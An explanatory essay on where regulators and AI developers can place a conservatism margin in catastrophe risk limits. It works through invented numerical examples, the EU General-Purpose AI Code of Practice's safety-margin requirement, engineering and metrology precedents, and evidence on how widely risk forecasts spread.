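# Where to apply a conservatism margin in AI catastrophe risk limits

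## What is a conservatism margin, and where can it be put?

A conservatism margin is caution deliberately added to a risk limit so that errors are less likely to let an unacceptable risk through. Engineers routinely add such margins, so a lift's cables can hold far more people than the sign in the cabin allows. In AI governance, the limits concern catastrophes that a very capable general-purpose AI model might cause or help someone cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a loss of human control over the model.

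A catastrophe risk limit compares an estimate with a tolerance. The estimate is the probability that the catastrophe happens over a stated period, usually calculated by the company that built the model. The tolerance is the highest probability of that catastrophe that a regulator, or failing that the company, will accept. Estimates for AI are poor because there have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts rely on modelling and expert judgement. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) called the results "still highly unreliable". A margin is one response, leaving room for error in case the estimate is badly wrong.

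One can add a conservatism margin by raising the risk estimate, lowering the risk tolerance, or requiring safeguards at a lower level of capability than the estimate alone would justify. The effect of each is easier to see after tracing the steps from a laboratory test to a release decision.

### From a test result to a decision

Testers first ask the model exam-style questions, set it practical tasks and try to coax it into giving dangerous help. Some studies measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The company uses the results to judge the model's capability level, for instance whether it could guide someone with no laboratory training through growing a pathogen.

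Analysts use a risk model to estimate risk from an AI model's capabilities. The risk model describes the paths from what the AI model can do to actual harm, including who might try to cause it, how often, how much the AI model's help would matter, and how bad the result would be. In its simplest form, the estimate is attempts × chance of success × harm. If the estimate is above the tolerance, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters on the AI model's answers, access for vetted users only, or better protection against theft, and then estimate the risk again.

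The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a new model leads to a biological attack which kills at least 1,000 people and which would have failed without the model. The developer's analysts expect two groups a year to make a serious attempt with the model's help. They think the model adds 1 in 10,000 to each attempt's chance of success, and that one successful attack in ten would kill at least 1,000 people. Their estimate of the risk is therefore 2 × 1/10,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 50,000 per year. (The last factor is a probability because the limit concerns attacks above a fixed death toll. To estimate expected deaths, an analyst would multiply by the number of deaths instead.) This is a median estimate, meaning the analysts think the true probability is as likely to be higher as lower.

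So the model passes, with an estimated risk five times lower than the tolerance. A margin is added deliberately, so this gap doesn't count as one, and a single wrong input can eliminate it. If ten groups a year make an attempt instead of two, the estimate rises to exactly 1 in 10,000, which equals the tolerance. A cautious regulator might therefore insist on a factor of ten, where a factor is the number by which one multiplies an estimate or divides a tolerance to create a margin.

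The invented tolerance is generous compared with those in other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion. The round figure keeps the arithmetic easy, and the logic would be the same at 1 in 10 million.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues call the tolerance in the example a risk threshold. It is a limit, set in advance, on how much estimated risk is acceptable, and it covers both likelihood and severity. Their examples come from older industries. In American aviation, for instance, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

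A risk limit means little until it is clear which harms it covers, over what period, and whether it applies to all the risk or only the risk that the new product adds. US rocket launch regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is nearly the same total. Applying that combined limit to each hazard separately would have roughly tripled the permitted risk.

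A capability threshold is a level of capability, also fixed beforehand, at which further safety measures become necessary. It does not include a probability. Testers need to determine whether the model can do a certain thing, which they can check far more directly than how many terrorists will use it. But capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared.

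Risk thresholds are better in principle. They concern the harm itself, they allow the same limit for cyberattacks as for pathogens, and a company that has fixed its limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever estimate it got was fine. But someone has to estimate the risk, and Koessler and colleagues point out that the necessary knowledge is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. The developer in the example can judge fairly well how much its model helps an attacker, but it is poorly placed to judge that there will be two attempts a year rather than ten.

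They therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to build and release. In the example, with two attempts a year and one success in ten large enough to count, the risk reaches the threshold of 1 in 10,000 when a model adds 1 in 2,000 to each attempt's chance of success. The capability threshold is therefore the level at which a model adds that much. The new model adds 1 in 10,000, a fifth of that amount. Someone still has to work out which test results correspond to 1 in 2,000, which is probably harder than the calculation.

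The paper recommends that, as long as risk estimates are unreliable, risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company with good reason to distrust the estimates might even keep a capability threshold that they suggest is too lax. The paper also warns against ignoring likelihood. In 2024, companies mostly set their capability thresholds by asking whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm. According to the paper, this could make the thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model and defences may improve.

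### Three places on one graph

All the placements can be shown on one graph. The horizontal axis is the model's capability, and the vertical axis is the yearly probability of the catastrophe, with each step up a factor of ten. A rising curve shows the estimated probability for a model at each level of capability, before any further safeguards. A flat line at 1 in 10,000 marks the tolerance. The capability threshold is the capability at which the curve meets this line. The new model is a dot on the curve to the left of that point, so its estimated probability is below the tolerance.

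A margin on the estimate raises the whole curve by a factor of ten. The dot rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000, which is above the line, so the model now needs safeguards. A margin on the tolerance lowers the line to 1 in 100,000 and leaves the curve unchanged. The dot stays at 1 in 50,000, which is now above the line.

A margin on the trigger leaves the risk curve and the tolerance line unchanged. The trigger is the measured capability level at which safeguards become due. It is the same as the capability threshold unless a margin sets it lower, so that a model reaches it while the estimated risk is still below the tolerance. How much lower to set it is a separate decision. Converting a factor of ten in probability into test points or effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms, a rough scale of capability) requires either the risk model or a rule of thumb.

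Koessler and colleagues put their "margin of safety" in the tolerance. They argue that the more a regulator fears letting a dangerous model through, relative to holding back a harmless one, the lower it should set the limit. They think the margin should be larger when the harm is more consequential and harder to reverse. The drawback is that a margin can hold back models whose risk is acceptable. In the example, if the developer's estimate of 1 in 50,000 is correct, a tenfold margin holds back a model with a fifth of the risk the regulator had said it would accept.

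A conservatism margin allows for error in risk estimates, whereas a strict tolerance reflects society's aversion to the harm itself. The Dutch nuclear regulator accepts an accident that kills ten people at a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, but one that kills a hundred only at 1 in 10 million, so ten times the deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. That rule reflects a dislike of large accidents and would make sense even if every estimate were perfect. When a tolerance and a margin are combined into a single limit of 1 in 100,000, a reader who sees only that number cannot tell how much of it comes from aversion to the harm and how much from doubt about the estimates, and so cannot tell how far to relax it when the estimates improve.

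### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

Where to put a margin is now a practical question because European regulators ask for one. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", broadly the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 and describes it, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies meet those duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. In July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter might indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

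The chapter, part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describes much the same process as the one above. Signatories test the model (Measure 3.2), build a risk model (3.3) and estimate the probability and severity of harm (3.4). They then decide whether the risk is acceptable (4.1) and may go ahead only if it is (4.2).

It is also the best evidence on whether the 2024 advice still stands, and mostly it does. Signatories must sort risk into tiers defined by model capabilities, and they may add risk estimates to the definitions. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The Commission therefore now endorses reliance on capability thresholds as the norm. The code only partly follows the advice to define a risk threshold first. Signatories must estimate the risk and justify why their tiers keep it acceptable,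 but an estimate can be a word such as "moderate", and Measure 4.1 does not require them to state a tolerance as a number. The agreement between the code and the 2024 study is not independent confirmation, since Anderljung, the study's third author, was a vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the code. He and his co-authors had wanted risk thresholds to play a more direct part once estimates improved. The drafters kept estimates optional in the tiers, which suggests that they did not think estimates had improved enough by mid-2025.

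The margin comes in Measure 4.1. When signatories apply their criteria to each risk, they must do so "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to be appropriate for the risk, and it has to take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three things:

- the sources of the risk, for example a model whose capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment, for example testers who failed to draw out everything the model could do, or similar assessments that proved inaccurate in the past;
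- the safeguards, which people may get around, switch off or subvert.

The measure contains no number and does not settle whether the margin belongs on the estimate, the tolerance or the trigger. Its examples suggest different answers. If a model improves after the assessment, its dot on the graph moves to the right. If testers missed something, they put the dot too far to the left. The difference between what a model shows in testing and what skilled users could get from it is called the elicitation gap. A poor record of past assessments is a reason to distrust the height of the curve. Weak safeguards do not appear on the graph, because the curve shows the risk before anyone adds safeguards. None of the examples is a reason to doubt the tolerance, although a regulator could lower the tolerance to cover all of them.

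A single number is also hard to apply in practice, because a company can multiply its risk estimate by ten only if the estimate is numerical. A company that reports its risk as "moderate" could instead move the rating up a category or set its trigger earlier. That may be part of why the drafters settled for "appropriate". A framework template from METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, does not settle where the margin belongs, since it lists safety margins under both the evaluation method and the decision process.

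The code does require a company to give details of its safety margins to the regulator before it puts a model on the market. Under Measure 7.2, these details go in the report that the company sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The experts who led the drafting asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code's text.

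Some guidance has come out on other clauses. The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reported that in July 2026 the AI Office discussed with the signatories how to monitor models after release, and took the position that companies may invoke marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Those clauses depend on how much risk a model adds to what already exists. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, deals with who inside a company is responsible for risk. No Commission guidance on the size or place of the margin had come to light by early November 2026, three months after the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. A company that multiplied the example's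 estimate by ten and one that multiplied it by 1.1 could both call their margin appropriate, at least until the AI Office objected, but only the first would have to add safeguards before release.

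## Is inflating the estimate the same as tightening the tolerance?

For one estimate, one factor and one yes-or-no decision, they are the same. Call the factor k. A regulator who inflates the estimate applies the rule

k × estimate ≤ tolerance

and a regulator who tightens the tolerance applies the rule

estimate ≤ tolerance ÷ k.

Dividing both sides of the inflated inequality by k gives the tightened one, and the direction stays the same because k is positive. So a model that passes under one rule passes under the other.

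In the running example, the model fails under either rule with a factor of ten, as the graph showed. Once the factor is applied, the estimate is twice the limit under both rules, so the developer needs safeguards that halve the risk. With any factor up to five, the model would pass under both.

A regulator who treats the two rules as interchangeable in general is also assuming that the factor is the same for every model and every kind of risk, that the multiplied figure makes sense as a probability, and that nobody uses that figure for anything except the comparison. All three assumptions are hard to satisfy with AI risk estimates.

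### Factors that depend on the evidence

Some parts of a risk estimate can rest on much better data than others. Suppose a different model, under the same tolerance of 1 in 10,000 (100 in a million), could lead to the catastrophe in two ways. The analysts have good data on the first scenario and estimate its risk at 8 in a million a year. They have little data on the second, and their best guess is 1 in a million. They decide that a factor of 2 is enough for the first estimate and that the second needs a factor of 100.

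| Risk per year, in a million | Best estimate | Factor for this evidence | Estimate × its own factor | Estimate × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario with good data | 8 | 2 | 16 | 80 |
| Scenario with poor data | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 9 | | 116 | 90 |

The model fails with separate factors, which give a total of 1.16 in 10,000, but passes with a uniform factor of ten, which gives 0.9 in 10,000. Most of the difference comes from the scenario with the smaller best estimate, because the analysts know least about it.

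A regulator could reproduce the failure by dividing the tolerance by 13 instead of ten, but only for this particular mix of evidence. Two other models could each have a total best estimate of 9 in a million, with all of the risk coming from well-studied scenarios in one and from guesswork in the other. The first model's inflated total would be 18 in a million, so it would pass easily. The second's would be 900 in a million, so it would fail by a wide margin. No single limit on the best estimate can pass one and fail the other, since their best estimates are identical. To use a factor that varies with the evidence, the regulator has to apply it to each scenario's estimate before adding up the total.

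Separate limits for each scenario don't really solve this. If the regulator gave each scenario half the tolerance and then divided by 2 and by 100, the limits would be 25 in a million and 0.5 in a million. The model in the table would correctly fail, but so would a model with a risk of 30 in a million from the well-studied scenario and none from the other, even though its inflated total of 60 in a million is below the tolerance. To set these limits, the regulator would also have to know how good the evidence was before seeing it.

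Varying the factor also gives developers a reason to study poorly understood scenarios. If the developer pays for a study that justifies cutting the factor on such a scenario from 100 to 20, the total falls from 116 to 36 and the model passes, even if the best estimate hasn't moved. Under a uniform factor, the same study wouldn't change the total. But someone has to grade the evidence, and the developer benefits from a favorable grade.

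Structural engineers already work this way, using partial factors. To check a beam, an engineer multiplies each load by its own factor and divides the strength of each material by another. The beam passes if its reduced strength still exceeds the increased loads. The usual European factors are 1.35 for the structure's own weight, which the engineer can calculate from the drawings, and 1.5 for loads that change, such as people and furniture. Concrete gets a larger factor than reinforcing steel because its strength depends on how builders mix and cast it.

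Structural codes also have something like a tolerance, a reliability target that depends on how bad a failure would be, whereas the partial factors depend mostly on how uncertain each quantity is. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, a post on the LessWrong forum that collects risk limits from many industries, lists the European targets for buildings. Converted into probabilities, they allow a yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 74,000 for farm buildings that people don't normally enter, 1 in 780,000 for homes and offices, and 1 in 10 million for grandstands and concert halls.

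A beam's strength corresponds more closely to the strength of an AI company's safeguards than to the tolerance, because strength is a physical quantity that an engineer can get wrong, whereas a tolerance is a choice. If a company says its filters stop 90% of attackers, a partial factor of two on the share that gets through would raise that share from 10% to 20%. The engineering precedent therefore supports putting caution on each uncertain input, but not shrinking the tolerance. Engineers can base their factors on load surveys and material tests, while AI analysts have nothing comparable for the number of people planning an attack.

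### Probabilities too large to multiply

Multiplying a probability by ten works at 1 in 50,000, but it turns 20% into 200%, which is not a probability. The pass-or-fail rule still gives an answer, because 200% is above any tolerance. For the same reason, a tenfold factor would rule out every estimate above 10%, however generous the tolerance.

The usual way round this is to multiply the odds instead of the probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 2.5, which converts back into a probability of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 71%. For rare events the odds and the probability are almost equal, so in the running example 1 in 50,000 becomes 1 in 5,001 instead of 1 in 5,000.

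Zamalloa-Chion writes all his limits in base-ten log odds, so multiplying or dividing the odds by ten adds or subtracts 1. The tolerance of 1 in 10,000 is about −4 and the developer's estimate is about −4.7. Inflating the estimate tenfold moves it to −3.7, and tightening the tolerance tenfold moves it to −5. Either way, the estimate is about 0.3 above the tolerance. The two adjustments are therefore equivalent as long as both the estimate and the tolerance are expressed as odds.

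Applying a tenfold margin to the probability in one case and the odds in the other can change a verdict. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 50% yearly chance of a much less serious event, and the estimate is 7%. Dividing the tolerance by ten gives 5%, so the model fails. Multiplying the odds of the estimate by ten gives about 43%, so the model passes.

Nobody would tolerate a 50% chance of a catastrophe, but some inputs to the calculation are large probabilities. In the running example, the analysts think that one successful attack in ten would kill at least 1,000 people. If a reviewer distrusts that input and multiplies it by ten, the calculation assumes that every successful attack would kill at least 1,000 people, and the overall estimate rises to 2 in 10,000. Multiplying the odds by ten instead raises the input to 53% and the overall estimate to 1.05 in 10,000. Both estimates are above the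 tolerance, but the second is only just above it.

### Reusing an inflated estimate

Companies and regulators want risk estimates for more than checking whether a risk exceeds a limit. Koessler and colleagues point out that limits expressed in common units, such as expected deaths, help a company spend its safety budget consistently across different risks. They add that a company could get the same benefit from the estimates alone, without setting any limit. But the estimates have to be comparable across risks, and they aren't if each is inflated by a factor that varies with the evidence.

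In the table's model, for example, the well-studied scenario is eight times as likely as the other on the best estimates, but about a sixth as likely on the inflated ones. Suppose each scenario has a safeguard that would halve its risk, and the company can afford only one. On the best estimates, the safeguard for the well-studied scenario removes 4 in a million a year, and the other removes 0.5. A manager who had only the inflated figures, 8 and 50 in a million, would choose the second safeguard, which removes an eighth as much risk.

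There may be a small chance that the risk is much higher than the guess of 1 in a million, and inflating the figure at least draws attention to that possibility. But the analysts can account for it by reporting the range around their guess, or by using the average over that range instead of the median. The manager would learn more from either than from a factor of 100 that someone chose for a release decision.

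A uniform factor keeps AI risks in the right order, but it distorts comparisons with anything estimated without a margin. In the running example, a safeguard that halves the risk prevents one attack per 100,000 years. If each attack would kill 1,000 people, the safeguard prevents 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.1 on the inflated estimate. A health ministry that could prevent 0.05 deaths a year by spending the same money elsewhere would choose the safeguard if it used the inflated figure, and would save a fifth as many lives.

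Margins can also compound by accident. Suppose the developer multiplies its estimate by ten and sends the regulator the result, 1 in 5,000, without mentioning the multiplication. The regulator, who doesn't trust developers, multiplies by ten again and gets 1 in 500. The total margin is now a factor of 100, which neither of them chose.

Inflated numbers are also harder to learn from. The analysts in the example expect two serious attempts a year. If the security services later count nine, the analysts will know their estimate was too low and can improve it. If they had published 20, with the margin already included, a count of nine would look reassuring.

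### Who should set which number

The estimate is a factual claim that analysts can get right or wrong, while the tolerance is a judgement about how much danger some people may impose on others, and no experiment can show that judgement to be mistaken. So the people best placed to estimate the risk may not be entitled to set the tolerance.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the tolerance, and better incentives, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. They also consider how cautious to be under great uncertainty a value judgement. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, argue similarly that deciding whether a risk is acceptable under the EU's AI Act takes both technical and moral judgement, and that neither the safety engineers nor their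 managers should settle the moral part alone. Someone has to find out what society accepts. In older industries that can be as simple as looking up a value in an approved standard, but no such standard exists for the newest AI models. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that many different stakeholders deliberate over the thresholds and that the thresholds include margins of safety.

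On this view, a developer who builds a tenfold margin into its risk estimate presents a decision about caution as a finding. The margin should be applied to the tolerance, where the regulator can choose it openly.

That argument is partly persuasive, but a margin also depends on how wrong the estimate might be, which is a question of fact. The answer depends on the data and methods, and the analysts know more about those than the regulator does. A regulator who picks one factor for every model without looking at the evidence is guessing at something the analysts could have told them.

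Metrology, the science of measurement, separates estimating a quantity from setting a margin for uncertainty. The standard account is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide for laboratories and regulators from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). One of its examples is a requirement that industrial waste water contain no more than 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. If a laboratory's measurements are uncertain by 1 nanogram per litre either way, a common rule is to accept a sample only if it measures 9 or less. The gap between 9 and 10 is called a guard band.

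The width of the band is r × U, where U is the measurement uncertainty calculated by the laboratory, conventionally two standard deviations. The multiplier r expresses how sure one wants to be, and a common choice is 1. With r = 1 and normally distributed errors, the chance of wrongly accepting a sample is at most 2.3%. OIML treats the choice of limits as a matter of "business or policy", so the laboratory supplies the uncertainty and policymakers decide how much protection they want against it. Neither has to alter the measured value or the legal limit of 10.

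A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. The guide describes a police radar with an uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more. This gives the benefit of the doubt to the driver, whereas the waste water example gives it to the people downstream. A developer who wants proof that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards is asking for the same treatment as the driver, which is hard to justify when a mistake could kill thousands of people.

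The metrology guide also assumes that the laboratory has corrected every known error before anyone sets the band. Likewise, testers who know they have understated a model's abilities should raise the estimate itself, and that correction is not part of the margin.

Dividing a probability limit by a factor serves the same purpose as subtracting a guard band. In the two-scenario model, the separate factors raised the total from 9 to 116 in a million, an overall factor of about 12.9. The regulator could instead leave the public tolerance at 100 in a million, calculate an acceptance limit of 7.8 for this model, and compare it with the uninflated estimate of 9, and the model would still fail. So even a margin that depends on the evidence can be applied to the limit, as long as each model has its own acceptance limit.

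AI regulators can copy the guide's division of labour, but they can't promise a figure like 2.3%. The guide covers a single measurable quantity whose errors have a known distribution, whereas no instrument measures the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and the analysts' view of their own uncertainty is itself an opinion.

### A visible estimate or a public limit

Keeping the best estimate visible lets other people reuse it, check it against events and knowingly add their own margin. It also shows why a model failed to meet the limit. A best estimate of 200 in a million against a tolerance of 100 in a million means the model needs safeguards, whereas a best estimate of 9 in a million that fails only because of its margin may mean the developer needs better data.

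The argument for tightening the tolerance instead is that outsiders can more easily hold a company to a public limit. Anyone can see whether an estimate of 1 in 50,000 is above a published limit of 1 in 100,000. A margin inside the assessment is one judgement among many, and the company may choose it after seeing the test results. If the company in the running example then decided that its evidence was good enough for a factor of four, the inflated estimate would be 1 in 12,500 and the model would pass. Zamalloa-Chion goes further and says that abundant caution matters more than perfectly calibrated estimates. But he is also wary of regulation that calls for "fake low probabilities", and a very strict public limit might produce them.

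Few public risk limits exist so far because developers still rely mostly on capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. That framework's capability thresholds work as implicit tolerances, but they use phrases such as additional expected harm "at severe scale", which can't be tightened by a numerical factor such as ten. The reviewers ask for a maximum acceptable risk, ideally stated as a probability and a severity.

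A public limit also needs a fixed baseline. *Open Problems* warns that developers increasingly judge the risk a model adds, but against different baselines, and that total risk could rise unnoticed as those baselines shift. In the running example, the limit covers attacks that would have failed without the new model. Suppose the developer assumes instead that attackers already have a rival's model that gives nine-tenths as much help. The new model then adds only 1 in 100,000 to each attempt's chance of success, and the estimate drops to 1 in 500,000. This meets even the tightened limit of 1 in 100,000, although the model is just as capable as before.

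A regulator could get much of what both sides want by publishing the rule for choosing the factor before testing begins. Metrologists call this a decision rule, and OIML describes it as something to establish and document in advance. For AI, the rule might specify the tolerance, the baseline, and a factor of 2 for scenarios with good data and 100 for scenarios without. The developer would then publish its best estimates and the grade it gave each piece of evidence. Outsiders could redo the multiplication, and any argument would be about the estimates and the grades.

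## Why can a tenfold factor be too small?

The factors of 2 and 100 in that rule are invented. To choose real ones, a regulator has to know how far off risk estimates tend to be. A factor of ten gives 95% protection only if about two-thirds of estimates land within a factor of four of the truth. There is little evidence that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are that accurate, and some evidence that they aren't.

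### How much error a factor of ten absorbs

When analysts estimate a very small probability, they are usually wrong by some factor. If they estimate 1 in 50,000, the true risk might be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 500,000, a tenfold error either way. True risk here means the probability that someone with full knowledge of the attackers, the model and the defences would give. A simple way to model such errors is to treat the estimate as the median and assume that the base-ten logarithm of true risk ÷ estimate follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The true risk then has a lognormal distribution. The standard deviation of the logarithm, s, is the spread in orders of magnitude. If s = 1, the true risk is within a factor of ten of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

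This shape suits risk estimates because analysts calculate them by multiplying. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the sum of many independent errors tends towards a bell curve. The running example multiplies three inputs. If each has an independent error with a spread of 0.5, the total spread is √(3 × 0.5²), or about 0.87. If all three errors move together, perhaps because the same analysts are too optimistic about every input, the total spread is 1.5. Estimates with more steps have more error.

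A factor k covers the true risk when that risk is no more than k times the estimate. Under the lognormal model, the chance of this is Φ(log₁₀ k ÷ s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For a factor of ten, the chance is Φ(1 ÷ s). Since 95% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.645, a 95% chance of covering the true risk requires a factor of 10^(1.645 × s). The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^((s × ln 10)² ÷ 2) times its median.

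| Spread s, in orders of magnitude | Chance that a factor of 10 covers the true risk | Factor needed for 95% cover | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 7 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 84% | 44 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 290 | 390 |
| 2 | 69% | 1,950 | 40,000 |

The chance that a tenfold margin covers the truth falls slowly as the spread grows, which makes the margin look more protective than it is. An estimate with no margin already covers the truth half the time, so at a spread of 2 the tenfold margin adds only 19 percentage points. The factor needed for 95% cover grows exponentially with the spread.

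Suppose the spread is 1 in the running example. The developer's estimate of 1 in 50,000 is a fifth of the tolerance, but the true risk has a 24% chance of exceeding the tolerance. A tenfold margin stops this model. But a model with an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would just pass, and its true risk would still have a 16% chance of exceeding the tolerance.

The last column is the biggest problem for a regulator who works with medians. Suppose analysts think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The chance of an attack next year is the average of the two, about 1 in 200, and nearly all of it comes from the higher possibility. The mean is therefore the number to compare with a limit on how often catastrophes may happen. In the running example, a spread of 1 puts the mean at about 1 in 3,500, nearly three times the tolerance, while ten times the median is only 1 in 5,000.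 At any spread above about 0.93, a tenfold factor on the median provides hardly any margin, because it doesn't even cover the gap between the median and the mean.

The lognormal model is inaccurate at the top end because it allows probabilities above 1. With a spread of 2, the formula gives the running example a mean yearly risk of 80%, and most of that comes from values above 1. Counting every such value as 1 lowers the mean to about 2%, which is still nearly a thousand times the median. At a spread of 1 the correction makes almost no difference, and for risks this small it doesn't change the two middle columns. The model also assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low, so analysts have to correct any known bias, such as an elicitation gap, before using the table.

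### How far AI risk estimates spread

Nobody can measure s directly for AI catastrophes, because none have happened to compare with the estimates. The closest substitutes are how much forecasters disagree and the ranges analysts put around their own estimates.

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record on questions that resolve within a couple of years. They explained their forecasts in writing, discussed them in teams and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives a median probability of human extinction by 2100 of 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI,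 the medians were 3% and 0.38%, an eightfold gap.

The individual answers were much further apart. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted them into yearly risks. Of 163 forecasts of extinction from AI, seven were exactly zero, and he left those out. The median of the rest was about 1 in 7,800 a year. The 5th percentile was about 1 in 83 million and the 95th was about 1 in 170, which is 489,000 times as high. If the forecasts follow a lognormal distribution, those two percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation, s, is about 1.7 orders of magnitude.

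That number overstates the problem for anyone choosing a margin. The 5th percentile of the forecasts is some 10,000 times below the median, but the 95th is only 46 times above it. The overall ratio is so large mainly because some forecasters think extinction from AI is nearly impossible, and a margin doesn't have to guard against their being right. The upper half alone looks like a spread of about 1, for which the table gives a 95% factor of 44. The mean forecast is 9 times the median, so a tenfold factor would just cover it.

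How the question is asked can matter even more. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of extinction from AI was 2% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as dying from lightning, and asked them for a "1 in X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, with no new information about AI. The examples and the format changed together, so it isn't clear which caused the drop, and experts with settled views would presumably move less.

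Published estimates from outside the tournament vary at least as much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the mean forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, was 5% by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 points. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate was one in six, with about 10 points from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

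Forecasting extinction by 2100 means guessing about machines that don't exist yet, whereas a release decision concerns one model that testers can examine. Estimates for a release decision might well be better, and experts and superforecasters have agreed more closely in the tournament organisers' later work on AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. Quantitative risk models are a better guide here because, like the running example, they break an attack into parts.

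*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of these risks. For one, in which criminals break into small companies and demand a ransom, nine cybersecurity experts estimated each input for AI systems of increasing ability, discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. A language model also answered the same questions in the role of five different experts. For inputs that were probabilities, its answers were within 6% of the human ones on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were up to 70% lower. When the inputs were combined, the human estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. Changing who estimates the inputs can therefore shift the result by more than a tenfold margin covers, even when the risk model stays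 the same.

The human experts also disagreed with each other most about quantities, and this disagreement was larger for more capable AI. The number of attempts per year in the running example is one such quantity.

The experts' combined distribution for total risk was so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the values. A lognormal distribution is that skewed only if its spread is more than about 0.59, and a tenfold factor stops giving 95% cover when the spread reaches 0.61. This is a rough reading, because the real distribution was a mixture of nine people's views and not a lognormal, and the researchers call their results illustrative. But it suggests that a factor of ten is borderline even for a familiar crime with plenty of past cases.

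Ranges can be much narrower for things that people have counted. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The analysts who made that estimate reviewed 27 earlier ones and combined victim surveys with data on security spending. The top of the interval is ten times the bottom, which corresponds to a spread of only 0.3. The top is also only twice the central estimate, so a tenfold factor on this number would be more than enough.

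The other inputs are less well known than this one, which concerns crime without AI. Every dollar figure that Anterola and colleagues calculate scales with it, so any error in it carries through to their results. They multiply it by their own assumptions about how AI changes the number of attacks, how often attacks succeed and who gets access. They report single values and have not yet carried the ranges through the calculation. For biological attacks, the running example, they found too little evidence to support any number.

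Their results also show that the size of the margin doesn't matter when the estimated harm is far above the limit. They estimate that public access to one of the most capable models adds $67.9 billion a year in expected harm, against a reference limit of $1 billion. Even if the true cybercrime baseline is at the bottom of its interval, the estimated harm is over $13 billion. If the developer instead restricts access to vetted users, the estimate is close enough to the limit that the verdict depends on the assumptions, and a margin could decide it.

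### Disagreement and error

The spread of forecasters' opinions could overstate or understate the error in a consensus estimate, because forecasters can disagree widely when the middle of the group is about right and agree closely when all of them are wrong.

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On those questions, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. This is a little evidence that a group's median is closer to the truth than the spread of individual forecasts suggests.

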